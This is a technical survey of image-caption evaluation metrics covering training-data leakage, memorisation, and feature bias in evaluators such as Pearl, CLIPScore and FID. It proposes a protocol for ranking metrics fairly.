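The gain specific to duplicates, $I$, is 5.2 points (95% interval 4.1 to 6.4), and 7.2 points for the matched control. The control had as little training data as the deduplicated model, but it kept the whole advantage on duplicated samples and had almost none on unseen images, so training set size cannot explain the result.

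The near-zero gain on image-only samples does not prove that sharing an image is harmless. Most of these samples have the lowest possible human score, so 71% of the comparisons between them are ties, which τ ignores, and nearly any model gets the rest right. Among the 958 image-only samples above the lowest score, the gain was 2.6 points, close to the 2.2 points on comparable samples with unseen images. This sample is too small to rule out an effect of a few points.

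Deduplication does make the metric worse in general. The released Pearl was also 1.1 points better on Composite, which duplicates don't affect. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because deduplication deletes every judgment from Polaris's validation and test sets, which the matched control keeps. Subtracting the gain on unseen images removes this effect from $I$.

The models saved after each epoch, or pass through the training data, provide more evidence. If Pearl is memorising the duplicates, its advantage should grow with more epochs. The table shows the average τ on the duplicated Polaris samples across all training runs that included the duplicates.

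| Epoch | Trainings with / without duplicates | τ with | τ without | Gap | Gap on all other samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 / 3 | 32.05 | 29.53 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 9 / 3 | 34.08 | 28.72 | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 8 / 3 | 36.28 | 28.94 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 / 2 | 37.99 | 28.29 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1 / 1 | 38.69 | 28.25 | 10.4 | 0.1 |

The figure of 10.4 compares only one training run on each side, because the others had stopped by then. The trend was already clear after three epochs, when eight runs remained on one side and three on the other. A lack of useful data alone would not explain why one model fell further behind with each epoch on exactly the samples the other had trained on, but stayed level with it on the rest.

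The size of the inflation is also arbitrary, because it depends on which epoch is kept. Pearl's training script keeps the epoch with the best validation score, but that score varies by at most half a point within a run. Small chance differences therefore determine whether the duplicates inflate the score by 3 points or 10. Hirano and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, reported a single run.

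For DENEB, by contrast, the released training set added 0.9 points on duplicated samples and 0.6 on unseen images. The difference of 0.3 is not significant (interval −0.1 to 0.8). A control with randomly removed samples gave almost the same estimate, but its interval was just above zero (0.02 to 0.67), so a very small effect is possible. Across epochs, DENEB's gap on duplicated samples grew from 0.1 to at most 0.9 points.

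### Why Pearl memorised more than DENEB

Both training sets contain the true test scores, so the difference cannot come from the labels. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to repetition and the model. Spica stores each duplicated pair once per rating, or 6.4 times on average, while Nebula stores it once. Pearl therefore trains on the same item about six times in every epoch.

They tested this by cross-fitting, which measures memorisation without removing data. They divided the images of a training set into five parts and trained five models, each on all but a different part. Each item was therefore in the training data of four models but not the fifth. The average τ of the four, minus the τ of the fifth, measures how much training on an item raises τ. They used three learners on the output of frozen encoders: a linear model (ridge regression, which penalises large weights), a three-layer neural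 network, and the architecture of Polos.

| Training set → test set | Copies of each duplicated pair in training | Linear model | Three-layer network | Polos architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebula → Polaris | 1 | +2.0 | +3.2 | – |
| Spica → Polaris | 6.4 | +2.1 | +8.4 | – |
| Polaris → Spica | 6.4 | +3.2 | +10.7 | +6.3 |
| Polaris → Nebula | 6.4 | +5.6 | +21.4 | +10.9 |

On samples with unseen images, where the five models are in the same position, the differences stayed within 0.4 points of zero.

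Repetition seems to affect only models that can memorise. In the two rows with the Polaris test set, going from one copy to 6.4 left the linear model's gain unchanged but raised the network's from 3.2 to 8.4 points. The comparison does not fully isolate repetition, because Spica's training set is also far larger and shares more items with the test set.

The 21.4 points in the last row are twice the 10.7 above them, even though the training set is the same and the test items are largely the same. This is probably because Nebula's test scores are averages. A network that has memorised all the ratings of a caption has in effect learned their average, and it can match that average much better than the individual ratings scattered around it.

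DENEB memorised less than Pearl despite being larger, with about 133 million trainable parameters to Pearl's roughly 119 million, so capacity here is not simply a matter of size. Pearl's published learning rate is also twice DENEB's, and the audit did not vary this setting. Repetition is well supported as a cause of memorisation, but it is still unclear why one architecture is more prone to memorising than another.

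### Which published numbers are affected

Leakage does not affect the headline results of the papers that introduced Polos, DENEB, Pearl and Rigel. Each paper reported results on test sets with at most 0.1% of their items in the metric's own training data, and Zhang and colleagues closely reproduced those results on most of the sets.

The DENEB, Pearl and Rigel papers all compare their metric with Polos on the Nebula test set, a quarter of which is in Polos's training data. Zhang and colleagues retrained Polos with and without those items and found that including them raised its score by 1.7 points. That is more than the 0.2-point lead over Polos that Matsuda and colleagues reported for DENEB (54.1 against 53.9, with an encoder of similar size) and the 0.4-point lead that Hirano and colleagues reported for Pearl, but less than Rigel's 2.5-point lead when it had references. Because the leak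 raised Polos's score, the published table probably understates DENEB's advantage.

Training on several collections at once can also leak test items. In *EXPERT*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision-language judge on the training sets of Polaris and Nebula together and reported 61.1 on the Polaris test set and 54.9 on Nebula's. They noticed that the two collections share image-caption pairs and merged the duplicates. They wrote that they used the test splits "to ensure no overlap with the training data". But some test items in one collection appear in the other's training set, and EXPERT's released training files contain 50.2% of the Polaris test samples and 24.4% of the Nebula ones. Nobody has retrained EXPERT without these samples, so it is unknown whether they inflated its scores. Two facts suggest that any effect is modest. Merging left only one copy of each shared pair,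 and EXPERT also led the other reference-free metrics on Composite, where it did not benefit from leaked test items.

Zhang and colleagues could not retrain Rigel, because only its inference code and one finished model are public, so they compared its lead over an untrained judge on different groups of Polaris samples. The lead was 2.2 points on duplicated samples and 1.7 on unseen images, which is not a significant difference. However, the same method recovered only about half of Pearl's known inflation, so it could miss inflation of a few points. A large effect is less likely given how Rigel was trained. *RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) fitted the judge to Spica's image ratings for a single epoch, and Pearl's gap was still only 2.5 points after one epoch.

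### Detecting bad captions and ranking the rest

Even without duplicates, τ can mislead because it combines two abilities. Each of these test sets contains many captions with the lowest possible human score, most of which belong to a different image. Detecting such captions is useful, but it is a different skill from deciding which of two acceptable captions is better.

The two parts can be separated exactly. Suppose $n_L$ of the $n$ samples have the lowest human score and the other $n_A$ score above it. A pair of lowest-score samples is tied in the human score, so it contributes nothing to τ. The remaining pairs either have one sample from each group, which tests detection, or have both samples above the lowest score, which tests ranking.

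There are $n_L n_A$ detection pairs. The share that the metric puts in the right order, with ties counted as half, is the AUC, a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The number of concordant minus discordant detection pairs is then $n_L n_A (2\,\text{AUC} - 1)$. Among the ranking pairs, the corresponding difference follows from the τ of the samples above the lowest score, written $\tau_c(A)$. The formula for $\tau_c$ divides the number of concordant minus discordant pairs by

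$$K = \frac{n^2}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of distinct human scores. Write $K_A$ for the same quantity computed only from the samples above the lowest score. The difference among the ranking pairs is then $K_A\,\tau_c(A)$, and dividing both parts by $K$ gives

$$\tau_c = \frac{n_L n_A}{K}\,(2\,\text{AUC} - 1) + \frac{K_A}{K}\,\tau_c(A)$$

The two fractions are the weights of detection and ranking. They depend only on the make-up of the test set, so they are the same for every metric.

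For 100 captions rated on a five-point scale, of which 25 have the lowest score, $K$ is 100² × (4/5) / 2 = 4,000.

- There are 25 × 75 = 1,875 detection pairs. A metric that gets 1,800 right and 75 wrong has an AUC of 0.96. These pairs add 1,725/4,000 = 0.43 to τ.
- There are 2,775 ranking pairs. Say that people tie on 775 of them, and the metric gets 1,300 right and 700 wrong. These pairs add 600/4,000 = 0.15.

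The total is 0.58, and detection accounts for 74% of it. Perfect detection would add only 0.04. A metric that detected the 25 bad captions perfectly and gave all the others the same score would still reach 1,875/4,000 = 0.47, although it could not rank the acceptable captions.

The real test sets look much like this example. The table shows the best metric that Zhang and colleagues could rank on each.

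| Test set | Samples with the lowest score | Best τ | AUC | Share of τ from detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 24% | 60.5 | 0.967 | 70% |
| Spica | 26% | 63.1 | 0.974 | 73% |
| Nebula | 26% | 55.9 | 0.984 | 68% |
| Composite | 28% | 66.3 | 0.900 | 61% |
| Flickr8k-Expert | 58% | 59.9 | 0.895 | 86% |
| Flickr8k-CF | 88% | 40.4 | 0.931 | 97% |

Detection is nearly solved on the three recent sets, and even comparing texts without the image can do most of it. On Polaris, the ranked metrics that aren't based on word overlap all have an AUC between 0.96 and 0.97, but their τ above the lowest score ranges from 20 to 33. With the Polaris weights of 0.45 for detection and 0.55 for ranking, differences in detection account for about one point of overall τ between the best and worst of these metrics, and differences in ranking account for about seven.

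Reporting the two parts separately changes the ranking of some metrics. On all three recent sets, CLIPScore does better than BLEU-1, which counts shared single words, when all samples are included, but BLEU-1 does better on the samples above the lowest score. CLIP learned to tell matching captions from mismatched ones and may be of little use for judging which of two matching captions is more complete or better worded, whereas BLEU-1 compares captions with references. RefCLIPScore, which also uses references, makes up most or all of the difference.

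As a reference point for the ranking scores, Zhang and colleagues calculated how well one person's rating agrees with the average of the other people who rated the same caption. On Polaris, above the lowest score, that agreement is 31.1; 22 of 31 metrics are significantly below it, and three judges are significantly above it. A single rating is a noisy estimate of the general opinion, so a metric that follows the general opinion closely can agree with a given rating better than another person does. The result therefore does not show that the three judges are better than people at judging captions.

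### Five rules and a new ranking

The audit ends in a protocol for comparing metrics.

1. Rank a learned metric only if its training data contain no sample of the test set. If they do, retrain it on deduplicated data, and if that is impossible, list it without a rank.
2. Report τ over all samples and τ above the lowest score. Where captions have several ratings, also report how often the metric prefers the caption that people prefer, out of two for the same image.
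3. Test differences between metrics on the same random redraws of the test images, correct for the number of comparisons, and say which metrics are indistinguishable from the best.
4. Train a learned metric at least three times, average the results and state how the final epoch was chosen.
5. Show the agreement between people on the same samples, as orientation and not as an upper limit.

The fourth rule can have a large effect. On Flickr8k-Expert, τ varied by up to 5 points between epochs of a single Pearl training run. The released Polos model scores 56.5 on the same benchmark, while three retrainings averaged 54.7.

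Zhang and colleagues applied the protocol to 33 metrics, including the linear model as a minimal learned metric and three zero-shot judges, each with and without references. The judges were vision-language models given only a prompt, with no training on human ratings. The table gives τ over all samples, with the rank in brackets.

| Metric | Polaris | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
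| InternVL3.5-8B judge, with references | 60.5 (1) | 55.9 (1) | 55.4 (17) | 64.7 (4) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B judge, with references | 60.3 (2) | 55.5 (2) | 53.8 (23) | 65.6 (2) |
| Linear model, SigLIP encoder | 59.5 (4) | 54.7 (4) | 58.1 (5) | 59.4 (14) |
| Polos | 58.9 (7) | 52.6 (12) | 54.7 (20) | 58.8 (17) |
| DENEB | 58.3 (10) | 54.0 (7) | 56.3 (12) | 59.6 (13) |
| Pearl | 57.6 (12) | 54.3 (6) | 58.5 (3) | 62.3 (8) |
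| Rigel, with references | not ranked | not ranked | 59.0 (2) | 66.3 (1) |

Zero-shot judges that use references take the first three places on Polaris, Nebula and Spica, and on Polaris and Spica no other metric is statistically tied with them. Rigel, the fine-tuned judge, leads on all three older benchmarks, though on Flickr8k-Expert it is the version without references that comes first, with 59.9. Test items duplicated in the training data can change which metric ranks first. Pearl trained on the released Spica data would have come first on Polaris in 99.8% of the redraws, whereas the deduplicated Pearl comes twelfth. The general drop in scores from deduplication does not explain that fall, since adding a point to Pearl's score would still leave it behind the linear model.

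The linear model's fourth place is awkward for the designers of regression metrics. It has better inputs because it uses SigLIP, a newer encoder than CLIP, but it still roughly equals Polos on the recent sets when it uses CLIP's features.

Polos, DENEB and Pearl cannot be reliably ranked on the recent test sets, Polaris, Nebula and Spica. Only one of the nine pairwise differences between the metrics is significant, and their order changes from set to set. On the older benchmarks, eight of nine differences are significant, and Pearl always ranks first and Polos last. Polos does best relative to the others on Polaris, the collection it was trained on. Mild domain over-fitting would produce this pattern, but the differences are too small to establish it. The recent sets are large, but many of their entries are obvious mismatches or repeated ratings of one caption. Polaris has only 539 usable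 comparisons between two captions of the same image, while Flickr8k-Expert has 14,605.

The judges' lead also has weak points. On Flickr8k-Expert, several judges are in the leading group for captions rated above the lowest score but only in the middle over all samples, so they rank acceptable captions well but are less good at detecting bad ones. InternVL3.5 sometimes begins its answer with a block of reasoning, and filling in an empty block beforehand changed its τ on Flickr8k-Expert by 2.4 to 3.0 points, more than the gap between most neighbouring metrics. When a caption mentioned two women and the photograph showed a woman and a man, a judge marked it down as people did, while the learned metrics placed it near the top. But a judge also underrated a correct caption because of a misspelt word.

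Zhang and colleagues left out judges that run on proprietary models because companies change or withdraw those models and outsiders cannot inspect their training data. The open judges' training data cannot be fully checked either, because their developers have not documented the pretraining data image by image. These judges may therefore have seen the COCO and Flickr photographs with their reference captions. Human scores for candidate captions are much less likely to have been in that data, but no one can check whether the metrics at the top of the new ranking fully satisfy its first rule.

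## Feature bias: how easily detected features can change a ranking

An evaluator can rank two systems wrongly even when its training data is clean and the test material is familiar. This happens when it gives a feature more or less weight than people do, and that feature is more common in one system's captions than in the other's.

### The error in a comparison

Suppose that the quality of a caption is a weighted sum of its features. People give feature $k$ the weight $v_k$, and the evaluator gives it $w_k$. A share $a_k$ of system A's captions have the feature, and a share $b_k$ of system B's. A's average score then exceeds B's by $\sum_k v_k(a_k - b_k)$ for people and by $\sum_k w_k(a_k - b_k)$ for the evaluator. Feature bias is the second gap minus the first:

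$$\text{bias} = \sum_k (w_k - v_k)(a_k - b_k)$$

A positive value favours A and a negative one favours B. Each set of weights adds up to 1 so that the sets are on a common scale. Otherwise, an evaluator whose weights were all twice as large as people's would look biased, although it would rank every pair of systems correctly.

Here is an invented example with three features:

| The caption gives the right | People's weight | Evaluator's weight | Rate for A | Rate for B | Contribution to bias |
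|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| object | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| action | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.12 |
| colour | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.10 |

People give A a score of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64 and B a score of 0.70, so they prefer B. The evaluator gives A 0.76 and B 0.60, so it prefers A. A's margin over B is −0.06 with people and 0.16 with the evaluator, and the bias is the difference between these margins, 0.22.

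The evaluator also overweights objects, but this doesn't bias the comparison because both systems name the right object equally often. Differences between the systems would cause no bias either if the evaluator's weights were correct. Errors on different features can also cancel. If the two systems' colour rates were swapped, colour would contribute −0.10 and the total bias would be only 0.02.

A larger test set would leave the bias at 0.22. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) describes metrics as biased estimators with low variance and human ratings as unbiased estimators with high variance. In machine translation, it found that metrics could be better than people at picking the better system when there were few human judgments or the systems were close in quality. A small bias can therefore be acceptable if the metric is also less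 noisy than human ratings.

A weighted sum simplifies real preferences. A colour may matter a lot when it tells two football players apart and very little otherwise. But the formula still shows that both sets of weights and both systems' rates have to be measured.

### Blind spots, over-fitting and tuning

A blind spot is a kind of error that an evaluator misses in any caption. SPICE, for example, ignores grammar. This does not affect the ranking of systems that all write grammatical sentences. But if one system often writes ungrammatical ones, the blind spot becomes a feature bias in its favour.

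Feature bias can occur on the kind of material an evaluator was trained on, unlike domain over-fitting, which is a loss of agreement on unfamiliar material. The two can occur together, and may have done so when translation metrics reversed the order of DeepL and X-ALMA on German medicines documents. When developers tune to a metric, they change a system's output to raise its score, but feature bias can favour a system whose developers have never seen the metric.

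### Why agreement on single captions does not rule it out

The evaluator in the example agrees with people quite well on single captions. The Pearson correlation between its scores and the human scores is 0.73 if the three features occur independently within each system's captions and both systems supply the same number of captions. The difference between the two systems makes up only about 1% of the variance in the human scores. The rest is variation among captions from the same system, so a mistake about which system is better barely affects the correlation.

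*CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) found the same discrepancy in real data. It collected more than 6,000 human choices between two detailed captions of the same image, written by 14 vision-language models and by people. The table gives the share of pairs on which each metric agreed with people (including ties), and the Spearman correlation between the metric's ranking of the models and the human ranking.

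| Metric | Agreement on pairs of captions | Agreement on the ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| Caption length | 0.585 | 0.710 |
| METEOR | 0.576 | 0.785 |
| VDC-Score | 0.557 | 0.890 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.628 | 0.930 |

The first three metrics are in opposite order in the two columns. Choosing the longer caption agrees with people slightly more often than METEOR does, but it systematically favours wordy models. VDC-Score, which turns the reference into questions and has a language model check the candidate against them, makes more mistakes on single pairs but ranks the models better. Cheng and colleagues also compared each model's win rate under a metric with its win rate among people. The average difference was 8.2 percentage points for METEOR and 4.4 for GPT-4o.

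In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) tested whether the same metric score means the same translation quality for every system. They used 15 Chinese-to-English systems and xCOMET, whose scores for single segments had a correlation of 0.65 with human scores. An xCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for the system people ranked first and −10.2 for the one they ranked last. Converting metric scores to the human scale with one curve for all systems overrated the worst system by 2.0 points and underrated the best by 0.8. The worst system rose from 15th place to 12th.

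Part of this is regression to the mean, because a shared curve pulls every system towards the average with any noisy metric. That would shrink the gaps between systems but not normally reverse their order. The method also cannot identify which features of the translations distorted xCOMET's scores.

Leaving a whole group of features out of a metric may not change how well it agrees with people on single captions. CAPTURE, a metric for detailed captions, combines scores for objects, attributes and relations. *SC-Captioner* (2025) points out that, in CAPTURE's published results, removing the relation scores made no significant difference to the metric's agreement with people.

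### The premises of the 2019 argument

The warning that Sharif and colleagues gave about biased comparison rests on four premises:

1. The evaluator detects some features more easily than others.
2. It gives those features more weight than people do.
3. Captioning systems differ in how often they mention them.
4. The systems that mention them most are the ones with the same strengths as the evaluator.

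There is good evidence that CLIP detects some features better than others. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) found that CLIP and related models often overlook important objects near the edge of an image. Most of the visual information is present inside the network, but the network loses much of it when it condenses the image into a single embedding. A captioner that describes such objects correctly may get little credit from a metric built on that embedding.

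It is less certain that an evaluator gives more weight to the features it detects easily, because it could recognise colours perfectly and hardly use them. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) found that objects had more influence than attributes on the similarity of CLIP-type embeddings, probably because people who write captions name the main objects and only a few of their attributes. But the strength of this bias towards objects had no clear relation to how well a model recognised attributes. The greater influence of objects also complicates the 2019 list of easily detected features, which put colour and shape alongside objects.

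Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, measured how metrics respond when one feature of a caption changes. They wrote simple captions such as "There is a person and a sports ball" for 19,412 images, naming one, two or three objects. CLIPScore, rescaled from 0 to 1, rose from 0.449 for one object to 0.512 for two and 0.561 for three. Three-object captions with their words shuffled still averaged 0.540, well above the score for intact one-object captions. CLIPScore was also higher for captions that named a large object than for those that named a small one.

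Ahmadi and Agrawal did not judge whether the effects of number and size are good or bad. People may also prefer a caption that names three objects, in which case the evaluator's weight would be right. The shuffled captions are clearer evidence of a mismatch with people's preferences, since few people would prefer a scrambled sentence. Another test also provides clearer evidence. In it, they replaced the correct answer in a caption with the name of an object in the image. For one photograph, "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736, while the correct caption, "The color of the grass is brown", scored 0.405. Over 23,841 images and questions, the nonsensical captions averaged 0.526 and the correct ones 0.501.

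A full test of the second premise also has to measure how much weight people give each feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for preference models, which score chatbots' answers. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattering agreement with the user. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen only that feature, then asked three people to choose between the two versions in 100 pairs. On average, the features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive correlation (+0.36) with the choices of a reward model, which is a preference model used to train chatbots.

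Bharadwaj and colleagues trace this bias to the training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, labellers had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. This imbalance cannot be the whole explanation, because it was larger for lists, yet the reward models' choices differed from people's on only about 15% of the list pairs and on more than half of the jargon pairs.

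The third premise, that systems differ in their features, has been easy to check since *SPICE* (2016) introduced the SPICE metric, which can be split into separate scores for colours, counts and relations. The paper reported these scores for the entries to the 2015 COCO challenge. Each score is high when the items in the candidate caption match those in the reference captions and few of the reference items are missing.

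| Captions | Overall | Colour | Count | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.095 | 0.023 |
| MSR | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| Berkeley LRCN | 0.061 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.023 |

MSR, which used detectors trained to find particular nouns, verbs and adjectives in images, did better on colour than the human captions. Berkeley's system got less than half of MSR's score on colour but matched the human captions on relations. The two systems' overall scores are close, like those of A and B in the invented example. Extra weight on colour would widen MSR's lead, and enough extra weight on relations would reverse it.

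Current systems differ in similar ways. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), annotators corrected summaries that six models wrote of 196 short video clips. They corrected 47.4% of the summaries by Qwen3.8-27B and 41.5% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they made corrections of 16 words or more to only 12.0% of Qwen's summaries and 16.0% of Gemini's. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on how much weight small errors get.

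The study also suggests that people do not have one fixed set of weights. The same annotators recorded camera errors, such as describing a moving camera as a moving subject, in 2.7% of cases when they judged the summary of a clip and in 12.8% when they judged its description section by section. Part of the gap arises because the sections include a field for the camera, while a summary need not mention it. Khedia and colleagues think reading more closely also contributes, since annotators recorded every other kind of error more often too.

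The fourth premise has the least support in captioning, because direct measurements of such an effect come from image generators that share an encoder with their evaluator.

### Rare words and altered captions

The 2018 critic's badly misplaced weight was on words, not image features. Human captions contain many more rare words than machine captions, so a critic trained only on these two classes could get most answers right by looking for rare words. Cui and colleagues found that their critic tended to rate a string of random words as human-written. It also gave high scores to human captions taken from other images.

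The critic's failure on random words would not change a ranking by itself, because no serious captioning system writes them. But the weight that caused the failure could, because a system with a larger vocabulary would score higher even where its words did not fit the image. This critic was also better at telling human captions from machine captions than the later version that fixed the problem, so success at the training task was a poor guide to its quality as a metric.

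Cui and colleagues added three kinds of spoiled caption to correct these weights. Human captions from other images, often similar ones, train the critic to check whether a caption fits its image. Captions with shuffled words make word order matter. Captions with random words keep the critic from treating rare words as a sign of a human writer.

Cui and colleagues also added captions that a captioning system produced by sampling each word from its predicted probabilities, which gives a much wider vocabulary than always choosing likely words. Ordinary machine captions and these sampled captions each made up a third of the negative examples, and each kind of altered caption made up a ninth.

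Even with the new examples, a critic with a linear classifier still gave high scores to captions from other images. A linear classifier adds a contribution from the image and reference to a separate one from the candidate. For a given image and reference, the first contribution is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on the candidates' words. The critic needed a non-linear layer to learn whether the image and caption matched.

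On the 12 COCO entries, the altered captions raised the critic's system-level correlation from 0.821 to 0.939. Its correlation with the share of captions people thought were human-written rose from 0.807 to 0.949. With so few systems, a standard 95% interval is about 0.47 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.821 and 0.79 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.939. Both critics scored the same systems, so the improvement may be more certain than these overlapping intervals suggest.

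Sharif and colleagues also list the correlations with people's separate ratings of correctness and detail for the same 12 systems:

| Human judgment | Critic without altered captions | Critic with altered captions | LCEval | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Detail | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.15 |

The first critic's scores tracked detail much more closely than correctness. That would make sense if rare words raised the scores, since detailed captions probably contain more of them. The altered captions narrowed the gap between detail and correctness, as a correction of the weights should.

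Other metrics provide some support for the method. UMIC, which was trained to tell reference captions from similar but wrong ones, failed to rank an intact caption above its shuffled version in 9% of Ahmadi and Agrawal's cases, compared with 34% for CLIPScore. UMIC also uses a different network, so the training may not explain the whole difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was labelled as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of it remained.

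Altered captions can correct the weight a metric gives to a feature only if someone has thought to test that feature. Developers now cover many more kinds of error. In *BEiTScore*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) used a language model to change the objects, attributes, actions, counts and spatial relations in correct captions, and to swap who does what to whom. They also repeated and shuffled words. They trained their metric first to choose the correct caption over the altered one, and then on human ratings.

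They found that the first stage made little difference to agreement with people, and concluded that the usual benchmarks are not enough to assess a metric. The larger version of BEiTScore reached a τ of 59.5 on Composite with or without that stage, but the stage raised its τ on Flickr8k-Expert from 57.8 to 60.2. Its scores on Polaris and Nebula are harder to interpret because it was trained on both, and the two collections overlap.

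### References that captioners cannot see

As a remedy, Sharif and colleagues preferred to score captions against references hidden from the captioning systems, such as those of the COCO test set. This stops a system from copying the references or training on them. But hiding the references does not change the metric's weights or the features of the systems' captions, so it cannot remove feature bias in general.

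Captioning systems can also learn the style of the secret references from COCO's public captions. In the 2015 challenge, people ranked the human captions first, but CIDEr ranked them seventh and METEOR fourth, even though both metrics used the secret references. One entry used the nearest-neighbour method, which reuses captions from similar training images, and scored 0.060 on SPICE, close to the best system's 0.064. The word-overlap metrics also tended to penalise detail. BLEU-4 had a correlation of −0.63 with people's ratings of how detailed the captions were, so a metric can have a strong feature bias without using the image.

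Sharif and colleagues had to test LCEval with public references. It correlated at only 0.18 with detail, which suggests that its scores, too, rise little for details that the references leave out.

References can also favour a system whose style they share. Khedia and colleagues used BLEU-4 to score each model's summaries against the other five models' summaries that annotators had accepted or corrected. Qwen3.8-27B came third, although annotators had accepted its summaries least often. Part of its advantage came from references written by Qwen3.8-Max, a model from the same family. When the references came only from other developers' models, it fell to fourth, still ahead of two models that people had rated higher.

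## Image generators that share a trained encoder with their evaluator

It is easier to test whether an evaluator favours systems that share its strengths on image generators than on captioners. The standard metrics for generated images combine a trained encoder with a fixed formula that compares two sets of embeddings. Researchers can therefore swap the encoder and rescore the same images with the same formula. If the ranking of two generators changes, the encoder must be the cause. With a captioning metric such as Polos, changing the encoder means refitting the metric to human ratings. Researchers can also train an image generator on one encoder and see how its score changes under that encoder and others.

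### The Fréchet inception distance

The usual metric is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It measures how far a set of generated images, usually 50,000, lies from a set of real ones, so lower is better. The encoder is Inception-v3, a network that learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. FID uses the 2,048 numbers that Inception computes for each image just before the classification step:

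$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the mean embeddings of the real and generated images. The covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how much each number in the embeddings varies and how the numbers vary together. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

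For a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated images have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the distance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

FID cannot detect a flaw in generated images that leaves Inception's outputs unchanged. It also ignores everything about those outputs except their means and covariances. Suppose Inception output a single number per image, 3 for half of the real images and 7 for the other half. The mean would be 5 and the standard deviation 2. Generated images whose values followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would get a perfect FID of 0, even though many of them would have values near 5 and no real image does.

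The same formula works with any encoder. A Fréchet distance based on CLIP, for example, uses CLIP's embeddings of the same images.

### Seat belts and bow ties

Researchers had noticed that FID sometimes did not match human judgments, especially on images unlike those in ImageNet. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) studied portraits to find out why. FID was a standard metric for generated faces, even though ImageNet has no category for people or faces.

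They first computed the statistics of 49,999 generated faces, added one more image, and made a heat map of how strongly each region of that image affected FID. The most sensitive regions were typically outside the face, where Inception had detected a seat belt, a bow tie or an academic cap. In pictures of cats, for which ImageNet has several categories, the most sensitive regions were mostly on the animal.

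If FID depends so much on ImageNet classes, matching the proportions of those classes in real images should be enough to improve a generator's score. To test this, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues counted how often each class was Inception's top prediction in 50,000 real photographs. They then selected images from the output of StyleGAN2, a face generator, until the counts matched, without changing the generator or the individual images.

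A second experiment selected images more aggressively. It weighted 250,000 generated images to make FID as low as possible, then drew 50,000 images using the weights as probabilities. The table shows how much each selection lowered the Fréchet distance on faces, measured with four encoders.

| Encoder | Learned from | Matching the top class | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (FID) | ImageNet images and class labels | −11.3% | −66.4% |
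| ResNet-50 | ImageNet images and class labels | −8.5% | −37.0% |
| SwAV | ImageNet images without labels | −0.7% | −12.7% |
| CLIP | web images and captions | −0.7% | −4.3% |

The optimised weights reduced FID from 5.30 to 1.78. The selected images did not look clearly better, although a drop of that size would normally count as a breakthrough. Flawed faces were about as common among the images with the largest weights as among those with the smallest. Results were similar on four other image datasets, where FID fell by 42% to 72% and the CLIP distance by 5% to 11%.

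A further test showed that a few classes account for most of this effect. FID fell steeply even when the selection matched only the handful of classes that Inception rated most likely for each image. Matching classes from the middle of Inception's ranking lowered FID much less.

Percentages from different encoders are not strictly comparable. The CLIP distance might respond less to any change, including a real improvement. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues answer that the CLIP distance differed by about 40% between two generators of visibly different quality.

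### A generator that picked up ImageNet's classes

Those two generators were StyleGAN2 and Projected FastGAN. Both are generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Projected FastGAN's discriminator works on features from EfficientNet, a network pretrained to classify ImageNet images.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared faces generated by Projected FastGAN and StyleGAN2 when the two models had roughly equal FID and similarly varied output. Projected FastGAN's faces had many more distortions, and its CLIP distance was much worse. Projected FastGAN's own developers had found in a 2021 human preference study that its faces were worse and less varied than StyleGAN2's, despite its excellent FID.

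The likely explanation is that a discriminator sensitive to ImageNet classes pushes the generator to reproduce bow ties and seat belts in the right proportions, which improves FID. In the formula for feature bias, this means the generator produces more of a feature that the evaluator overweights. EfficientNet and Inception are different networks, but they share training data and a task.

This case is closer to the 2019 warning than the selection experiments are, because nobody chose the images to lower FID. However, the evidence covers only one pair of generators on one kind of image, and the scores are consistent with the explanation but don't rule out other causes.

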